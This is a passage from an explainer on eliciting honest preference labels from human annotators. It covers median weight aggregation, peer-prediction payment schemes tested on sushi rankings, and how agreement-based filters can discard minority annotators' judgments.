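The proposed compromise estimates each annotator's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature. If three people's weights for brevity are 0, 0.8 and 1, the average is 0.6 and the median is 0.8. If the first person reports −10 instead, the average falls to −2.7 but the median stays at 0.8. The method also chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

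This makes it approximately strategyproof. The most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The learned policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons increase. But the guarantee assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, so an output with 0.75 on sourdough and 0.5 on brevity would have to exist. If it did, Dev and Cleo would have no conflict. The method is therefore least certain to work when people want things that do conflict, such as detail and brevity.

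### Paying for honest answers

Peer prediction rewards annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the project doesn't need to know the correct answers. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a payment for comparisons. Ada compares answers 1 and 3, Ben compares 7 and 3, and Cleo compares 7 and 1. Two answers match if both people choose the first option listed or both choose the second. Ada's payment is

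2 × (1 if she matches Ben) − 2 × (1 if she matches Cleo)

If Ada prefers answer 1 to answer 3, this suggests that answer 1 is strong and answer 3 is weak. Ben is then more likely to prefer answer 7 to answer 3, and Cleo is less likely to prefer answer 7 to answer 1. If these probabilities are 60% for Ben and 40% for Cleo, Ada's expected payment is 0.4 for telling the truth and −0.4 for lying. If everyone answers at random, the expected payment is zero.

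The researchers calculated these payments from 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of them would have received a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half for random answers. The researchers had chosen a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 mostly from one part of Japan, to fit the theory's assumptions. This payment method can also require up to six times as many comparisons.

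A newer scheme pays annotators for simple agreement between their rankings. Paying for agreement usually discourages unusual opinions, because a reviewer who thinks a paper is weak but expects everyone else to accept it earns more by accepting it too. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem disappears if all annotators perceive the same underlying order with some error. Each honest comparison is then more likely than not to match another person's. An honest ranking is at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn any given amount or more, so honesty is best even for people who dislike risk.

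Neither scheme removes the ambiguity of sign, because if everyone reversed their answers, they would be paid the same as if everyone were honest. People may also coordinate on false answers that pay more than the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly played a peer-prediction game and could see their potential earnings. They quickly coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people who had no financial reason to be honest. The two newer schemes are designed to make such coordination less profitable, but calculations on existing sushi rankings can't show how paid workers would behave. The payments also wouldn't stop Dev if selling sourdough is worth more to him than the bonus.

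### When a filter silences a minority

Every method that measures reliability by agreement treats unusual opinions as evidence of error. In the pet project, most people judge by the animal, but an attentive annotator might always judge by the pose. If the two criteria favour the same photograph in half of the questions, she will match the majority 50% of the time. Dawid–Skene would then treat her answers as guesses and give them no weight, even though she never made a mistake.

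Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *You Are What You Annotate* that using a single "correct" label can exclude whole groups. A phrase that White annotators consider harmless may offend Black or Asian annotators, and a single label would record only one of these reactions.

Their alternative is to predict each person's answers separately. The model learns a short list of numbers for each annotator, or a summary of the labels that annotator gave elsewhere, and combines it with the text. This adds less than 1% to the model's size. It improved predictions on six of eight datasets, including one in which 1,059 people judged which of two texts was funnier. On that task, one model's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 58.2%. Adding the annotator's ID number to the text instead lowered accuracy to 52.1%.

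Modelling each annotator separately keeps minority answers in the data, but better predictions don't prove that those answers are sincere, because a model can also learn that one annotator always clicks left or that another always chooses answer 5. The researchers tested the model on the same annotators it had trained on, so they didn't show that the gains extend to people with no answer history. A developer who trains one policy for everyone must still decide how much each person's preferences should count. Test questions and repeated answers remain useful for that decision because the developer can use them to exclude annotators for inattention without penalizing them for disagreeing.
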